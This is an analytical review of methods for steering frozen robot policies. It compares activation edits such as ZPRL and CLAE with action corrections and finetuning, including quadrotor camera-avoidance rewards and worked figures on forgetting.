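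Yu and colleagues train the small network with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that stores past attempts and learns from them repeatedly, which is useful when attempts take up a real robot's time. A second network, the critic, predicts the future reward from the original embedding and h'. Δ alone would not be enough, because the same Δ leads to different actions when added to a different h.

The small network draws Δ from a squashed Gaussian, which failed completely on the quadrotors. One likely reason it works here is that the middle of the range is Δ = 0, which means no edit. The middle of the quadrotors' range of gains is 5.25, so a squashed Gaussian centred there would start by multiplying every selected feature by about five. But a Beta distribution that started uniform over the same range would have the same average, so the midpoint can't be the whole explanation. A robot arm also tolerates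 mistakes better than a quadrotor, which can crash after a few bad commands.

ZPRL's experiments do not add new aims, and the network that chooses Δ receives only what the frozen encoder and the bottleneck compute. Using ZPRL for something like camera avoidance would require giving that network the cameras' positions and changing the reward.

### How large and how compact the edit should be

On a simulated task in which the arm has to fit a square nut onto a peg, the unedited policy succeeded about 40% of the time. The outcome after training depended strongly on λ:

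| λ | Final success rate | Steps to reach 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.86 | 2.40 million |
| 0.15 | 0.95 | 1.54 million |
| 0.20 | 0.98 | 1.16 million |
| 0.25 | 0.96 | 1.15 million |
| 0.50 | 0.74 | Never reached |

Small edits change the behaviour too little, so learning is slow, but large ones move h' away from the vectors on which the decoder was trained. Yu and colleagues measured this distance and found that it grew with λ. They suggest starting with edits whose typical size is 10–20% of the typical size of h. The value of λ doesn't carry over from one task to another, and they used values from 0.1 to 1.25 in their simulations.

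The size of the bottleneck mattered less, within limits. Final success was 98 or 99% with 8, 16 or 32 numbers and 91% with 128. It fell to 68% with 4, probably because a vector that small leaves out information the task needs. Editing the whole embedding, without a bottleneck, did consistently worse than ZPRL. This resembles the quadrotor result, where editing selected features worked but editing all 30 numbers failed.

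Zhang, Sun and Xiu (2026), in *Beyond Noise Steering*, also found that edits of intermediate strength worked best. They use reward to learn a vector that they add to the activations inside a frozen action generator. On a simulated task of moving a can, the policy with the largest of three edit strengths learned fastest at first but then became unstable, while the one with the middle strength eventually reached 100%.

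That result also depended on having the network choose the noise from which the policy generates its actions. Editing the activations alone raised success from about 27% to 52%, and choosing the noise alone reached about 90%. ZPRL reached 98% on the same task by editing activations alone, though with a different base policy. ZPRL's decoder may account for some of the difference, because Yu and colleagues train it on demonstrations before trial and error begins, whereas Zhang and colleagues have to learn from the reward how their short code should change the activations.

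A robot can also learn from trial and error without using a reward to learn the edit. It tries random changes to h, keeps the attempts that succeed and retrains the policy to imitate them. Yu and colleagues compared ZPRL with a method of this kind on two simulated tasks. The imitation method did better after 250 attempts, but ZPRL had overtaken it by 500 and was still ahead at 1,000.

### Editing activations or correcting actions

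A residual action policy adds a learned correction to the frozen network's output. It needs no access to the activations, so an engineer should have a good reason for choosing a more complicated method.

One possible reason is smoother movement. While a residual policy is learning, it adds random corrections directly to the motor commands, which makes the robot jitter. In ZPRL, the random changes pass through a decoder and an action generator that have learned from smooth demonstrations. Yu and colleagues tested both kinds of policy on the same 150 starting positions in the square-nut task. They measured jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, in the successful attempts:

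| Method | Success rate | Average jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited policy | 37.3% | 10.0 |
| Action corrections | 90.7% | 32.3 |
| Action corrections, averaged over four steps | 90.0% | 27.5 |
| Action corrections, mild smoothing in training | 96.0% | 29.7 |
| Action corrections, strong smoothing in training | 73.3% | 19.2 |
| ZPRL | 98.7% | 19.7 |

The row for averaged corrections shows the setting with the lowest jerk and the highest success. None of the residual policies matched ZPRL on both measures, although ZPRL still had twice the jerk of the unedited policy. Mild smoothing closed most of the gap in success, so part of ZPRL's advantage in success may be due to how well the researchers tuned each method.

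A bottleneck also has fewer numbers to learn than a chunk of actions, but this doesn't seem to be the main reason for ZPRL's advantage. A chunk in this task has 40 numbers, and even with a bottleneck of 64, ZPRL reached 90% success after 1.29 million steps, compared with 1.68 million for the residual policy.

The two methods often reached similar final success rates on the eight simulated tasks. ZPRL's rate was 2 to 8 percentage points higher on seven tasks and one point lower on the eighth. Its advantage in speed was clearer, as it needed fewer steps to reach 90% success on all seven tasks where both methods reached that level.

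### Training on real robots

Yu and colleagues also trained ZPRL directly on real robot arms, in four tasks: placing half an orange on a juicer, flipping a model egg in a pan, opening a box with two latches and putting banknotes into a wallet. A person reset the scene after each attempt and told the program whether it had succeeded. Training took 3.5 to 12.5 hours and 330 to 1,350 attempts per task. Editing raised the average success rate by 33.7 percentage points. The banknote task took the most training, and its success rate rose from 20% to 77.5%.

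Learning on the real robot is possible because a failure in these tasks usually does little damage, such as dropping an orange or bending a banknote. Quadrotors that start with random edits would crash and break many parts.

ZPRL improves greatly on the unedited policies, but its advantage over action corrections is less certain. The researchers ran both methods on three of the tasks, and ZPRL finished about 12.5 percentage points ahead on the egg and 7.5 on the box. These leads amount to only five and three attempts, because each figure comes from one training run per method and a window of 40 attempts. The difference in smoothness was larger. On the orange task, average jerk was 46.3 m/s³ with ZPRL and 88.0 m/s³ with action corrections. On the egg task, action corrections made the arm shake so much that the researchers had to filter its movements before it could flip the egg.

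The learned edits were partly specific to the objects used in training. ZPRL succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with a real egg, which is much softer than the model egg. Pushing the spatula a few centimetres under the model egg was enough to flip it, but this did not work reliably with the real one.

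## Camera avoidance worked through, with its numbers

In Das and colleagues' (2026) camera experiment, the quadrotors had to spend as little time as possible in view of three cameras while reaching their goals without hitting anything.

The experiment took place entirely in simulation and used no camera images. Each camera is a half-disc on the floor plan with a radius of 2.5 m. A robot inside this area counts as visible at any height, even if a pillar would block the view. The task is therefore to stay out of marked areas, and the same reward would also suit a patch of floor where people are working. A robot can fly through a watched area, which reduces its reward but does not end the episode.

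### What the nine distances reveal

The steering policy has to work out where to fly from its 3 by 3 grid of distances to the nearest watched area. Suppose the grid points are 10 cm apart, as in the frozen policy's obstacle grid, and a robot is 2.7 m due east of a camera that faces east. The nine distances, in metres, are then:

| | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.102 | 0.202 | 0.302 |
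| Middle | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| South | 0.102 | 0.202 | 0.302 |

The number in the centre shows that the robot is 20 cm outside the watched area. The other eight show where that area is. A 10 cm step west reduces the distance by 10 cm, and a step north or south hardly changes it, so the camera must be to the west. If the robot were 1.5 m from the camera, the central number would be −1.0.

The grid covers only the nearest area, so it doesn't show whether a second camera watches the same spot. Das and colleagues say that negative values mark points inside a camera's radius, but they don't mention which way the camera faces. If the grid doesn't encode direction, a robot just behind a camera receives the same kind of numbers as one just in front of it, although only the one in front loses reward. The steering policy would then probably avoid the whole disc around each camera and take longer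 detours than necessary.

### The reward at one position

The task reward has three terms, each with its own weight:

r_task = w_zone·r_zone + w_margin·r_margin + w_goal·r_goal.

The exposure penalty r_zone is −1 for each camera that can see the robot. The goal term r_goal is minus the robot's distance from its goal, divided by that distance at the start of the flight. The soft margin r_margin depends on the distance D between the robot and the camera. For each camera that faces the robot, it is

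−η^κ, where η = (R_out − D)/R_out,

and it is zero if D is greater than R_out. The outer radius R_out is slightly larger than 2.5 m, so the penalty begins just before the robot comes into view. A larger exponent κ concentrates the penalty close to the camera.

To see how the terms work together, take an outer radius of 3 m, κ = 2 and weights of 1, 1 and 0.1. These values are only for illustration. A robot is 1.5 m in front of one camera, out of range of the other two, and halfway to its goal. The exposure penalty is −1. Since η = (3 − 1.5)/3 = 0.5, the soft margin is −0.25. The goal term is −0.5. The reward for this step is

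1·(−1) + 1·(−0.25) + 0.1·(−0.5) = −1.30.

Here is the same calculation for four positions, all halfway to the goal:

| Position | Exposure | Margin | Goal | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m in front of the camera | −1 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −1.30 |
| 2.4 m in front | −1 | −0.04 | −0.5 | −1.09 |
| 2.7 m in front | 0 | −0.01 | −0.5 | −0.06 |
| 1.5 m behind | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.05 |

The exposure penalty is the same at 1.5 m and 2.4 m from the camera, so on its own it would not reward a robot for moving away until it left the penalised area. The soft margin makes each step away from the camera slightly better than the last, which gives the algorithm a signal to learn from early in training.

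The penalties for crashes and contacts also apply. With these weights, one step of contact with C = 1 adds the same penalty as 40 steps at 1.5 m from the camera.

### How much the exposure fell

Das and colleagues ran the policy with and without edits in 1,000 configurations. They counted one exposure event each time step a camera could see a robot, so a robot in view of two cameras added two events per step.

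| | Exposure events per episode | Episodes without a collision | Robots reaching their goals safely | Average final distance from goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited policy | 3,596.6 | 99.1% | 92.4% | 0.530 m |
| Gains and offsets | 1,151.3 | 95.5% | 91.2% | 0.552 m |
| Gains only | 3,453.2 | 97.0% | 89.7% | 0.604 m |

The full edits reduced exposure by 68%, and almost as many robots reached their goals as before. However, collisions occurred in roughly four or five times as many episodes. The share of collision-free episodes fell to 95.5% in one version of the paper and 96.5% in another.

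Exposure events are easier to picture as seconds. In *QuadSwarm*, Huang, Batra and colleagues (2023) time their simulator for quadrotor swarms using 15-second episodes with 100 commands a second. Each episode therefore has 1,500 steps, as did the episodes in which Huang and colleagues trained the base policy. If the camera test with eight robots also used this timing, the average robot was in view for about 4.5 seconds without edits and 1.4 seconds with them.

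We can also check whether the unedited figure makes sense. Three half-discs with a radius of 2.5 m cover about 29.5 m², or 29.5% of a room 10 m long and wide. Eight robots scattered at random over this room for 1,500 steps would cause about

8 × 1,500 × 0.295 = 3,540

events, very close to the 3,596.6 that Das and colleagues measured. The match may be partly luck, since it rests on assumed settings, but it is what one would expect from a policy with no information about cameras.

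Gains alone cut exposure by only 4%, although the steering policy had the same features and the same kind of training. Offsets alone reduced exposure to 1,261.0 events, nearly as far as the full edits did, but only 45.8% of episodes were free of collisions. The offsets therefore seem to produce most of the avoidance, while the gains seem to help prevent crashes, possibly because a gain can weaken a strong feature much more than a small offset can. This may help the steering policy stop a turn once it has started. The exposure figure for offsets alone is hard to interpret, because a robot that crashes outside a watched area stays out of view for the rest of the episode.

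### Detours, fast crossings and robots that stop

The reward doesn't specify how a robot should avoid the cameras. Where there was a path with little exposure, the edited robots flew around the watched areas or crossed them quickly.

Both strategies reduce the total time in view, as a little geometry shows. A robot that flies past a camera along a straight line 1.5 m in front of it stays in view for

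2·√(2.5² − 1.5²) = 4 m.

At 1 m/s and 100 steps a second, this adds 400 exposure events. Flying at 2 m/s halves that to 200. Moving the line out to 2.4 m from the camera shortens the watched stretch to 1.4 m, which adds 140 events at 1 m/s. Moving it out a little further brings the count to zero, but it lengthens the flight and may leave less room between the robot and an obstacle.

In an example with denser camera coverage, the edits reduced exposure to zero, but some robots stopped short of their goals. Stopping can be the best response to the reward, so it doesn't necessarily mean that training failed. Suppose a robot is halfway to its goal, with 5 m and ten seconds left, and cameras can see 4 m of the remaining path. With the illustrative weights from before, waiting for 1,000 steps gives a penalty of 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 50. Flying on at 2 m/s gives a penalty of 200 for exposure and about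 6 for the distance from the goal along the way. Waiting therefore has a much smaller penalty, even if we ignore the soft margin. If the goal weight were 1 instead of 0.1, the penalty would be 500 for waiting and about 263 for flying on, so the robot should cross.

Stopping counts as success, and crossing quickly as failure, if the operator cares more about staying out of view than about arriving. For a delivery, the reverse is true. Das and colleagues set this priority before training by making exposure the main objective and giving the goal term a small weight. The steering policy has no input for changing the priority during a flight, so an operator who wanted a different balance would probably have to train another policy.

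The success rate counts a robot that stops well short of its goal as a failure. But a robot only has to end within 0.8 m of the goal, about eight times its own width. If the goal is just inside a watched area, the robot can stay outside it and still succeed.

Robots stopping short of the goal cannot explain much of the fall in exposure across the 1,000 configurations. Of the edited robots, 8.8% failed for any reason, including collisions, compared with 7.6% of the unedited ones. The average final distance from the goal rose by 2.2 cm, about the same as if one more robot in 140 had stopped 3 m away. Most of the improvement must have come from robots that reached the goal by a different path or at a different speed.

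### Correcting thrusts or choosing noise instead

A residual action policy could use the camera without editing the frozen policy's activations. It would receive the same nine distances and the same reward, and add its corrections directly to the four thrusts. It could produce combinations of thrusts that G never outputs, but it would have to learn more of the balancing that an activation edit leaves to G.

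The two approaches often reached similar success rates on robot arms, so the 68% reduction in exposure is not by itself a reason to prefer activation edits over thrust corrections.

Diffusion-noise steering applies to policies that generate their actions from random noise. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a reward to train a small second policy that chooses the noise given to the frozen policy. Like CLAE, it treats the frozen policy as part of the environment.

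The quadrotor policy does not start from noise, so an engineer would have to train a diffusion policy to imitate it before using noise steering. Without random exploration, the quadrotor policy gives one set of thrusts for each observation. A close imitation would therefore turn almost any noise into nearly the same thrusts, which might leave few distinct actions to choose from. Noise steering seems better suited to policies that learned from demonstrations in which people did the same thing in several ways.

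### Velocity and formation

The other two tasks in the study are closer to what the frozen policy was trained on. Das and colleagues used them to compare CLAE with the fixed SAE direction and the probe edit, which other researchers had developed for VLAs.

| | Velocity error (m/s) | Robots reaching goals, velocity task | Formation error | Robots reaching goals, formation task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
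| Unedited policy | 0.322 | 88.8% | 0.280 | 99.7% |
| Fixed SAE direction | 0.305 | 88.2% | 0.466 | 0% |
| Probe edit | 0.294 | 83.6% | 0.315 | 97.2% |
| CLAE, gains only | 0.318 | 86.1% | 0.276 | 98.9% |
| CLAE, gains and offsets | 0.085 | 89.9% | 0.086 | 99.4% |

In the velocity task, each robot had to follow a reference velocity that changed during the flight. CLAE reduced the tracking error by 74%, with large improvements in all three directions. The probe edit improved tracking by only 9%, and fewer robots reached their goals. The small improvement is expected, because the probe edit is fixed and cannot follow a changing velocity.

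In the formation task, two groups of four robots each had to fly in a square formation. An error of 0.280 means that a 50 cm side was off by about 14 cm on average, and CLAE reduced this to about 4 cm. In one example, the robots started in squares and had goals arranged in squares. The unedited robots drifted apart near an obstacle, while the edited ones stayed together. In another, the robots started in arbitrary positions and formed the square on the way. With the fixed edit, only 22.3% of episodes in this task were free of collisions, and the robots ended 3.7 m from their goals on average.

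The comparison puts the older methods at some disadvantage. Their developers designed them for single robot arms, and Das and colleagues describe them as the nearest existing methods rather than as methods made for these tasks. CLAE also receives more information, such as the relative positions of all three teammates. Its lead could come from this information, learning by trial and error, or both.

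The success rates in the formation task do not quite fit their definition. A robot should count as successful only if no robot collided during its episode, so the success rate should not exceed the share of collision-free episodes. With CLAE, however, 99.4% of robots succeeded, but only 98.5% of episodes were collision-free. Perhaps the researchers excluded only the robots that collided. The difference is small, but it makes the success rates harder to compare with those in other papers.

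CLAE reduced the error by 69% in the formation task, about as much as it reduced exposure to cameras. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but the edits do not seem to have been much less effective for cameras, even though the frozen policy had no information about them. However, the share of collision-free episodes fell more in the camera task, by 2.6 or 3.6 percentage points depending on the version of the paper, compared with 1.0 in the formation task and 0.3 in the velocity task. Detours may bring robots closer to obstacles and to one another, or the edits for this task may disturb the frozen layers more. The averages are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

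### Flights with real quadrotors

Das and colleagues also flew the formation task on real Crazyflie 2.1 quadrotors. The frozen policy, the SAE and the steering policy ran on each robot's microcontroller, unchanged from simulation. Huang and colleagues designed QuadSwarm for this kind of transfer, and it simulates slow motors, uneven thrust and noisy sensors.

Each robot estimated its position from the apparent motion of the ground below it (optical flow) and sent its position and velocity to the others by radio. In earlier flights of the base policy, Huang and colleagues instead located the robots with an external motion-capture system. The robots computed their distances to obstacles, up to a range of 2 m, from a list of obstacle positions that the researchers had supplied, rather than detecting the obstacles themselves.

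In the flights shown in the paper, the unedited robots reached their goals but split up around the middle obstacle, while the edited robots passed it as a group. These flights are good evidence that the whole method fits on a very small computer and that its edits can carry over from simulation to real robots. They provide less evidence about how reliably the method works, and none about camera avoidance, which Das and colleagues did not try on real robots.

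All three tasks also used the same base policy and edited the same 30 numbers. Das and colleagues expect selecting a few features to matter even more in wider layers. They had not yet tried CLAE on a VLA, where a layer outputs thousands of numbers per token and finding the right features is likely to be much harder.

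## When to edit, when to finetune, and how to combine them

Das and colleagues froze the quadrotor policy because they expected finetuning to damage its flying. Finetuning can do that, but how much depends heavily on the method. A robot that lacks a necessary movement may need finetuning anyway.

### Why finetuned networks forget

Finetuning changes whatever weights reduce the error on the new task, including weights that older skills depend on.

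Suppose a network has two weights and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In an old task, the input is (1, 1) and the correct output is 1, which the weights (0.5, 0.5) produce. In a new task, the input is (1, 0) and the correct output is also 1. Training on the new task alone raises w₁ to 1 but leaves w₂ at 0.5, because w₂ has no effect when x₂ is zero. The output for the old task is now 1.5. The weights (1, 0) solve both tasks, and training would have found them if it had included examples from the old task, a method called experience replay.

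Robots and game-playing agents face a further problem, because their behaviour determines what they train on. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał et al., 2024) describes agents that visit only some situations early in finetuning and, meanwhile, get worse at handling others they have yet to reach, even though the pretrained policy handled those well. With standard methods for preserving old skills, an agent scored over 10,000 points in one scenario of the dungeon game NetHack, compared with about 5,000 for the best earlier neural network.

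### How much robot policies forget

A common test of forgetting is to train a policy on several tasks in turn and measure how its scores on the earlier tasks change. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, training π0.5 on real robots with five tasks for one arm and five for two arms. With plain finetuning on demonstrations, scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 81.0 points out of 100 for one arm and 68.6 for two. With replay, they rose by 1.5 and 1.9 points.

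Replay needed little old data, but the training had to use it often enough. Storing 2% of the demonstrations prevented a loss, while storing 0.2% left a loss of about 9 points. When only 5% of the training batches came from the stored demonstrations, the loss was 21.1 points.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports similar results, though it sounds more optimistic. In simulation, two pretrained VLAs forgot almost nothing when training replayed 20% of the old data, whereas the success rates of small policies trained from scratch fell by 13 to 25 percentage points. Without replay, the two VLAs lost about 70 and 75 points on one set of tasks. Much of the underlying knowledge must have survived, because a few steps of further finetuning brought lost skills back.

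Another study found very little forgetting without any replay. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained VLAs by reinforcement learning and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which replaces a weight matrix W₀ with

W = W₀ + BA.

Training changes only B and A, which are long, thin matrices, and leaves W₀ frozen. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights and a rank of 8, that is 16,000 trained numbers instead of a million. Across three sets of simulated tasks, success on earlier tasks fell by 0.3 points on one set and 1.0 on another, and rose by 2.4 on the third. Success on tasks outside the training rose by 3.3 to 5.8 points. Removing any one of three ingredients significantly increased forgetting: the large pretrained model, LoRA or on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from its own current attempts.

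Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer an explanation for the last ingredient. They found that forgetting depends on how far finetuning moves the policy's behaviour on the new task, which they measure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π₀‖π) = Σₐ π₀(a)·ln(π₀(a)/π(a)).

Here π₀(a) and π(a) are the probabilities of action a before and after finetuning. Suppose a robot can pick up a can equally well from the left or the right, and it chooses the left 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning starts from the robot's own attempts, so it is unlikely to change this preference much. Finetuning on demonstrations that mostly show grasps from the right might reverse it to 10% left and 90% right. The robot would be no better at the task, but the divergence would be 0.9·ln 9 − 0.1·ln 9 ≈ 1.76.

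In a small experiment with images of digits, divergence from the original network accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when its labels came from the correct solution closest to the original network. Staying close to the old behaviour therefore seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm. The evidence from robots is more limited. It comes from a single case, in which OpenVLA was trained to pick up a can and then tested on whether it could still open and close drawers.

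Even policies that appear to forget nothing may have become fragile. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) finetuned π0 with replay and confirmed that it kept its earlier skills under familiar conditions. But when they changed the lighting, camera position, object layout and other details, they found that learning later tasks had reduced success on earlier ones by 40, 48, 42 and 16 percentage points on four sets of tasks. Replay had protected the skills only in scenes like those in the stored demonstrations.

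Finetuning can also damage abilities that robot tasks don't measure. POPE tests whether a vision-language model can tell which objects are in an image. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), training a model only on robot data cut its POPE score from 88.87% to 0.04%. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary questions about images did not prevent the decline. POPE asks yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 50%. The model that scored 0.04% had therefore probably stopped giving usable answers, though it may still have been able to recognise objects.

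### Editing against finetuning on the same task

Das and colleagues compared editing with finetuning on one task, flying in a square. They finetuned the quadrotor policy with the same formation reward and the same number of simulated steps as the steering policy, and also trained a new network from scratch:

| | Formation error | Episodes without a collision | Robots reaching their goals safely | Average final distance from goal |
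|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited policy | 0.280 | 99.5% | 99.7% | 0.271 m |
| Finetuned policy | 0.199 | 93.5% | 89.0% | 0.199 m |
| Network trained from scratch | 4.715 | 0% | 0% | Not reported |
| Edited policy | 0.086 | 98.5% | 99.4% | 0.281 m |

Editing produced a better square and did far less damage. The network trained from scratch never learned to fly stably, which is unsurprising because it had to learn both flying and formation within a training budget meant only for formation.

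According to the last column, the finetuned robots ended nearer their goals than the edited ones, but this figure may be a mistake. It equals the formation error to three decimal places, although one is a distance and the other a ratio. The two values also match in two other rows of the original table, those for the Gaussian steering policy (0.761) and the steering policy that edits all 30 numbers (0.797).

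Das and colleagues attribute the poor result of finetuning to catastrophic forgetting. Finetuning did start well and then deteriorate, as we would expect from forgetting. However, the formation reward still penalises collisions heavily and rewards progress towards the goal, so the policy kept training on these skills. Unstable training, for example from overly large updates, could also explain the decline. The formation reward drops the original penalties for spinning and heavy thrust, so finetuning may have weakened habits that the frozen layers preserve.

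The comparison is fair in that both methods had the same reward and budget, but the reported finetuning runs did not use techniques that work elsewhere, such as replay, low-rank updates or a penalty for moving away from the original policy. Stopping sooner might also have helped, since finetuning's early results were competitive. It is unclear whether the finetuned network received the steering policy's extra inputs, such as the position of the third teammate.

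Another simple option is to average the weights from before and after finetuning:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

*Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) found that parameter merging preserved a VLA's general abilities and made it more reliable on variations of the new task. But merging can also weaken the new skill. When Hu and colleagues used it while training on tasks one after another, average success on one set of tasks was 66.0%, compared with 81.2% for plain low-rank finetuning.

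The formation test therefore shows that editing beat one plain form of finetuning on one small network. It provides little evidence about a large VLA finetuned with LoRA and replay. The test also doesn't cover cameras, where finetuning would first require adding new inputs to the network.

### When a weight change equals an activation edit

Editing and finetuning are closely related. If a layer computes y = Wx and finetuning changes its weights by ΔW, its output changes by ΔW·x. Adding ΔW·x to the original layer's output as an activation edit has exactly the same effect.

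Nonlinear layers behave similarly as long as the changes are small. Take a layer that computes y = W₂φ(W₁h), where φ is a nonlinear function with slope φ′. Editing its input h by Δh changes the output by about

W₂[φ′(W₁h) ⊙ W₁Δh],

where ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. Changing the weights instead gives about

W₂[φ′(W₁h) ⊙ ΔW₁h] + ΔW₂φ(W₁h).

The first part matches if W₁Δh = ΔW₁h. The last term comes from the change in W₂. An edit to the layer's output can reproduce this term, but an edit to its input generally cannot.

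*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) does this analysis for the gated layers of current language models. Each block in these models has a skip connection, which adds the block's input back to its output. The paper recommends editing after this addition, where an edit can affect both the input and the output. Learning edits there came within 0.2–0.9% of the average accuracy of full finetuning and trained only 0.04% as many parameters.

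The equivalence breaks down for larger changes. Adila and colleagues illustrate this with a block that outputs x + ReLU(x), where ReLU(x) equals x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Finetuning the last weight of the block can multiply ReLU(x) by a number α but leaves x alone. A linear edit after the block multiplies the whole sum by a number β. For two inputs, the results are:

| | Output for x = −1 | Output for x = 1 |
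|---|---|---|
| Original block | −1 | 2 |
| Finetuning only | −1 | 1 + α |
| Editing only | −β | 2β |
| Both | −β | β(1 + α) |

Suppose the output should be 1 for both inputs. Finetuning alone cannot do this, because the output for −1 never changes. Editing alone cannot either, because it would need β = −1 for one input and β = 0.5 for the other. Using both works, with β = −1 and α = −2, which turns the block into −x + 2·ReLU(x), the absolute value of x.

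The example limits both methods to simple changes. A steering policy that sets a different β for each input would solve the problem without finetuning. The lesson for robots therefore applies mainly to fixed linear edits and small weight changes.

Training activation edits and weight updates together did not help much at first, because the two learned nearly the same thing. Adila and colleagues then added a constraint that keeps them in different directions, and the combination did up to 3.8% better than either method alone. All their tests used language models and examples with known answers. Training both on a robot from a reward would be harder, because each weight update would change what the edits do.

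### Adding skills first and aims afterwards

If the policy lacks a movement, the safer order is to collect demonstrations, finetune the policy, freeze it and only then train the edits. For example, once a robot has learned to flatten banknotes, an edit could make it slow down whenever someone reaches for a wallet.

The order of finetuning and editing matters because the SAE, the choice of features and the steering policy all depend on the robot policy's weights. If engineers finetune the robot policy after making the edits, the same edits may produce different actions, so they have to test every edit again and may have to retrain some.

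Recordings for the SAE or a probe should cover the conditions in which the robot will work. Ruiz and colleagues found that probes fitted to activations from familiar scenes estimated the gripper's position much less accurately when the scenes changed. Probes fitted to the changed scenes did better, so the activations still contained much of the information, but in a different form. An edit that relied on the original probes' readings could push the robot the wrong way.

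A single frozen policy can serve several aims. Das and colleagues use one SAE for all three quadrotor behaviours and give each behaviour its own features and steering policy. Switching off the edits and the SAE restores the original network exactly, so no edit can cause lasting forgetting. An active edit can still make the robot perform worse, as in the camera task, where collisions increased.

Keeping a fully finetuned copy for each behaviour takes much more storage than storing activation edits. A VLA with 7 billion weights at two bytes each occupies 14 GB, so five copies need 70 GB. Each copy also needs its own tests. LoRA updates are small too, and an engineer can also switch them on and off, so storage is not a reason to prefer activation edits over LoRA.

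Applying two edits at once is riskier than switching between them. If quadrotors have to hold a square formation and avoid cameras, one robot's detour around a camera may break the formation. Each steering policy learned its task with the other one off, so neither learned to balance the two tasks. Training one steering policy with both rewards is probably safer than adding two edits together.

### Writing a proven edit into the weights

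Editing activations at run time can be inconvenient on a robot whose inference software is built for a fixed network. Some edits can be made to the weights instead.

Suppose that a layer computes h = Wz and that d is a direction of length 1. Strengthening the part of h that lies along d gives

h' = h + a·d(d·h),

and changing the weights to W' = W + a·ddᵀW has the same effect for every input. With d = (0.6, 0.8), h = (2, 1) and a = 0.5, the part along d grows from 2 to 3 and h' is (2.6, 1.8). Setting a to −1 removes that part altogether.

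Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, turn a steering vector v into many small weight edits of this kind. For each neuron or attention head in a language model, they measure how closely its average output aligns with v, as a number g between −1 and 1. The strength of the edit to that component is

λ = sign(g)·max(|g| − ρα, 0)/(ρ(1 − α)),

where ρ and α control how many components change and by how much. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, components with g = 0.5, −0.35 and 0.1 receive strengths of 1, −0.5 and 0. The method therefore strengthens components that support the behaviour, weakens those that oppose it and leaves the rest alone. It needs no training. At the same performance on other tasks, it beat the best run-time steering method by 17.2% on safety and 9.8% on truthfulness.

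These methods work better for fixed edits than for a steering policy. The camera edits depend on distances that the quadrotor network does not take as input, so no change to its existing weights can reproduce them. An engineer would have to add those distances as inputs and train the enlarged network to imitate the edited policy.

A policy trained to imitate another can fail more often than the original in a closed loop. Das and colleagues trained a diffusion policy to copy the unedited quadrotor policy. In the camera task, only 27.3% of the copy's episodes were free of collisions, compared with 99.1% for the original. They attribute this to small errors that led the copy into unfamiliar situations. Another kind of network or better training data might do better, but a copied policy needs its own safety tests.

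### Whether later finetuning undoes an edit

An edit that survives in the weights may still stop working. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) wrote an edit for shorter replies into five language models and then finetuned all their weights. The edit cut the average reply from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens. The average was 68.6 tokens after supervised finetuning on a general dataset and 59.4 after reinforcement learning with a reward model.

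The five models behind the supervised average differed widely. In three, replies stayed as short as before or became shorter. In the other two, most or all of the effect disappeared, and one model's replies went from 72.1 tokens back up to 128.2, slightly above their original length.

Even when the behaviour reverted, finetuning undid at most 0.79% of the edit's change to the weights, so the models must have produced the old behaviour in another way. This limit held across all runs, including those with a second edit that suppressed a behaviour. The second edit lost 69% of its effect under supervised finetuning, probably because about 0.1% of the new examples showed the suppressed behaviour.

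Inspecting the weights is therefore not enough, and Glass and colleagues advise testing the behaviour after any further training. They also prefer run-time edits where possible, because an engineer can recompute them for the new weights. Their experiments did not include robots, but a robot's finetuning data could easily work against an edit in the same way. For example, ordinary demonstrations of fast movements might undo an edit that makes the robot more cautious.

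### Correcting actions and guiding the sampling

In robot-arm tests by Yu and colleagues, action corrections often matched the success rates of activation edits. On quadrotors, they did much worse than edits, even with the same inputs, reward and training budget. In the velocity task, editing reduced the error from 0.322 to 0.085 m/s. Action corrections reduced it only to 0.269 m/s, and almost no quadrotor using them reached its goal.

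One correction network can serve many tasks. In *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained such networks on 112 simulated tasks and tested them on 18 others that had been used to train the frozen base policy but not the correction networks. The average success rate rose from 23.3% to between 50.0% and 57.6%, depending on the design.

Part of this gain comes from a weak baseline. The researchers made the base policy choose new actions after every five steps, although it normally does so after every eight. At its normal setting, it succeeded 41.2% of the time without corrections, and the gain over that version was about 7 to 17 percentage points.

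The corrections also spoiled some attempts that would have succeeded. Depending on the design, this happened in 4.9–10.2% of attempts, while rerunning the base policy turned success into failure in 2.0%. Halving the corrections reduced the damage and raised overall success. The network needed broad training, because one trained on only two tasks reached 93.5% success on those and 1.0% on the 18 new ones. Training the largest network on all 112 tasks took 167 GPU-hours, or about 1.5 per task.

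Guided sampling needs no training of this kind, but it works only for policies that generate actions from noise. In *VLS* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model looks at the scene and writes a short program that scores a planned movement, for example by its distance from an object. At each step from noise to action, the method computes how the score would change with the plan and adds a push in the better direction:

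v̂ = v + λg.

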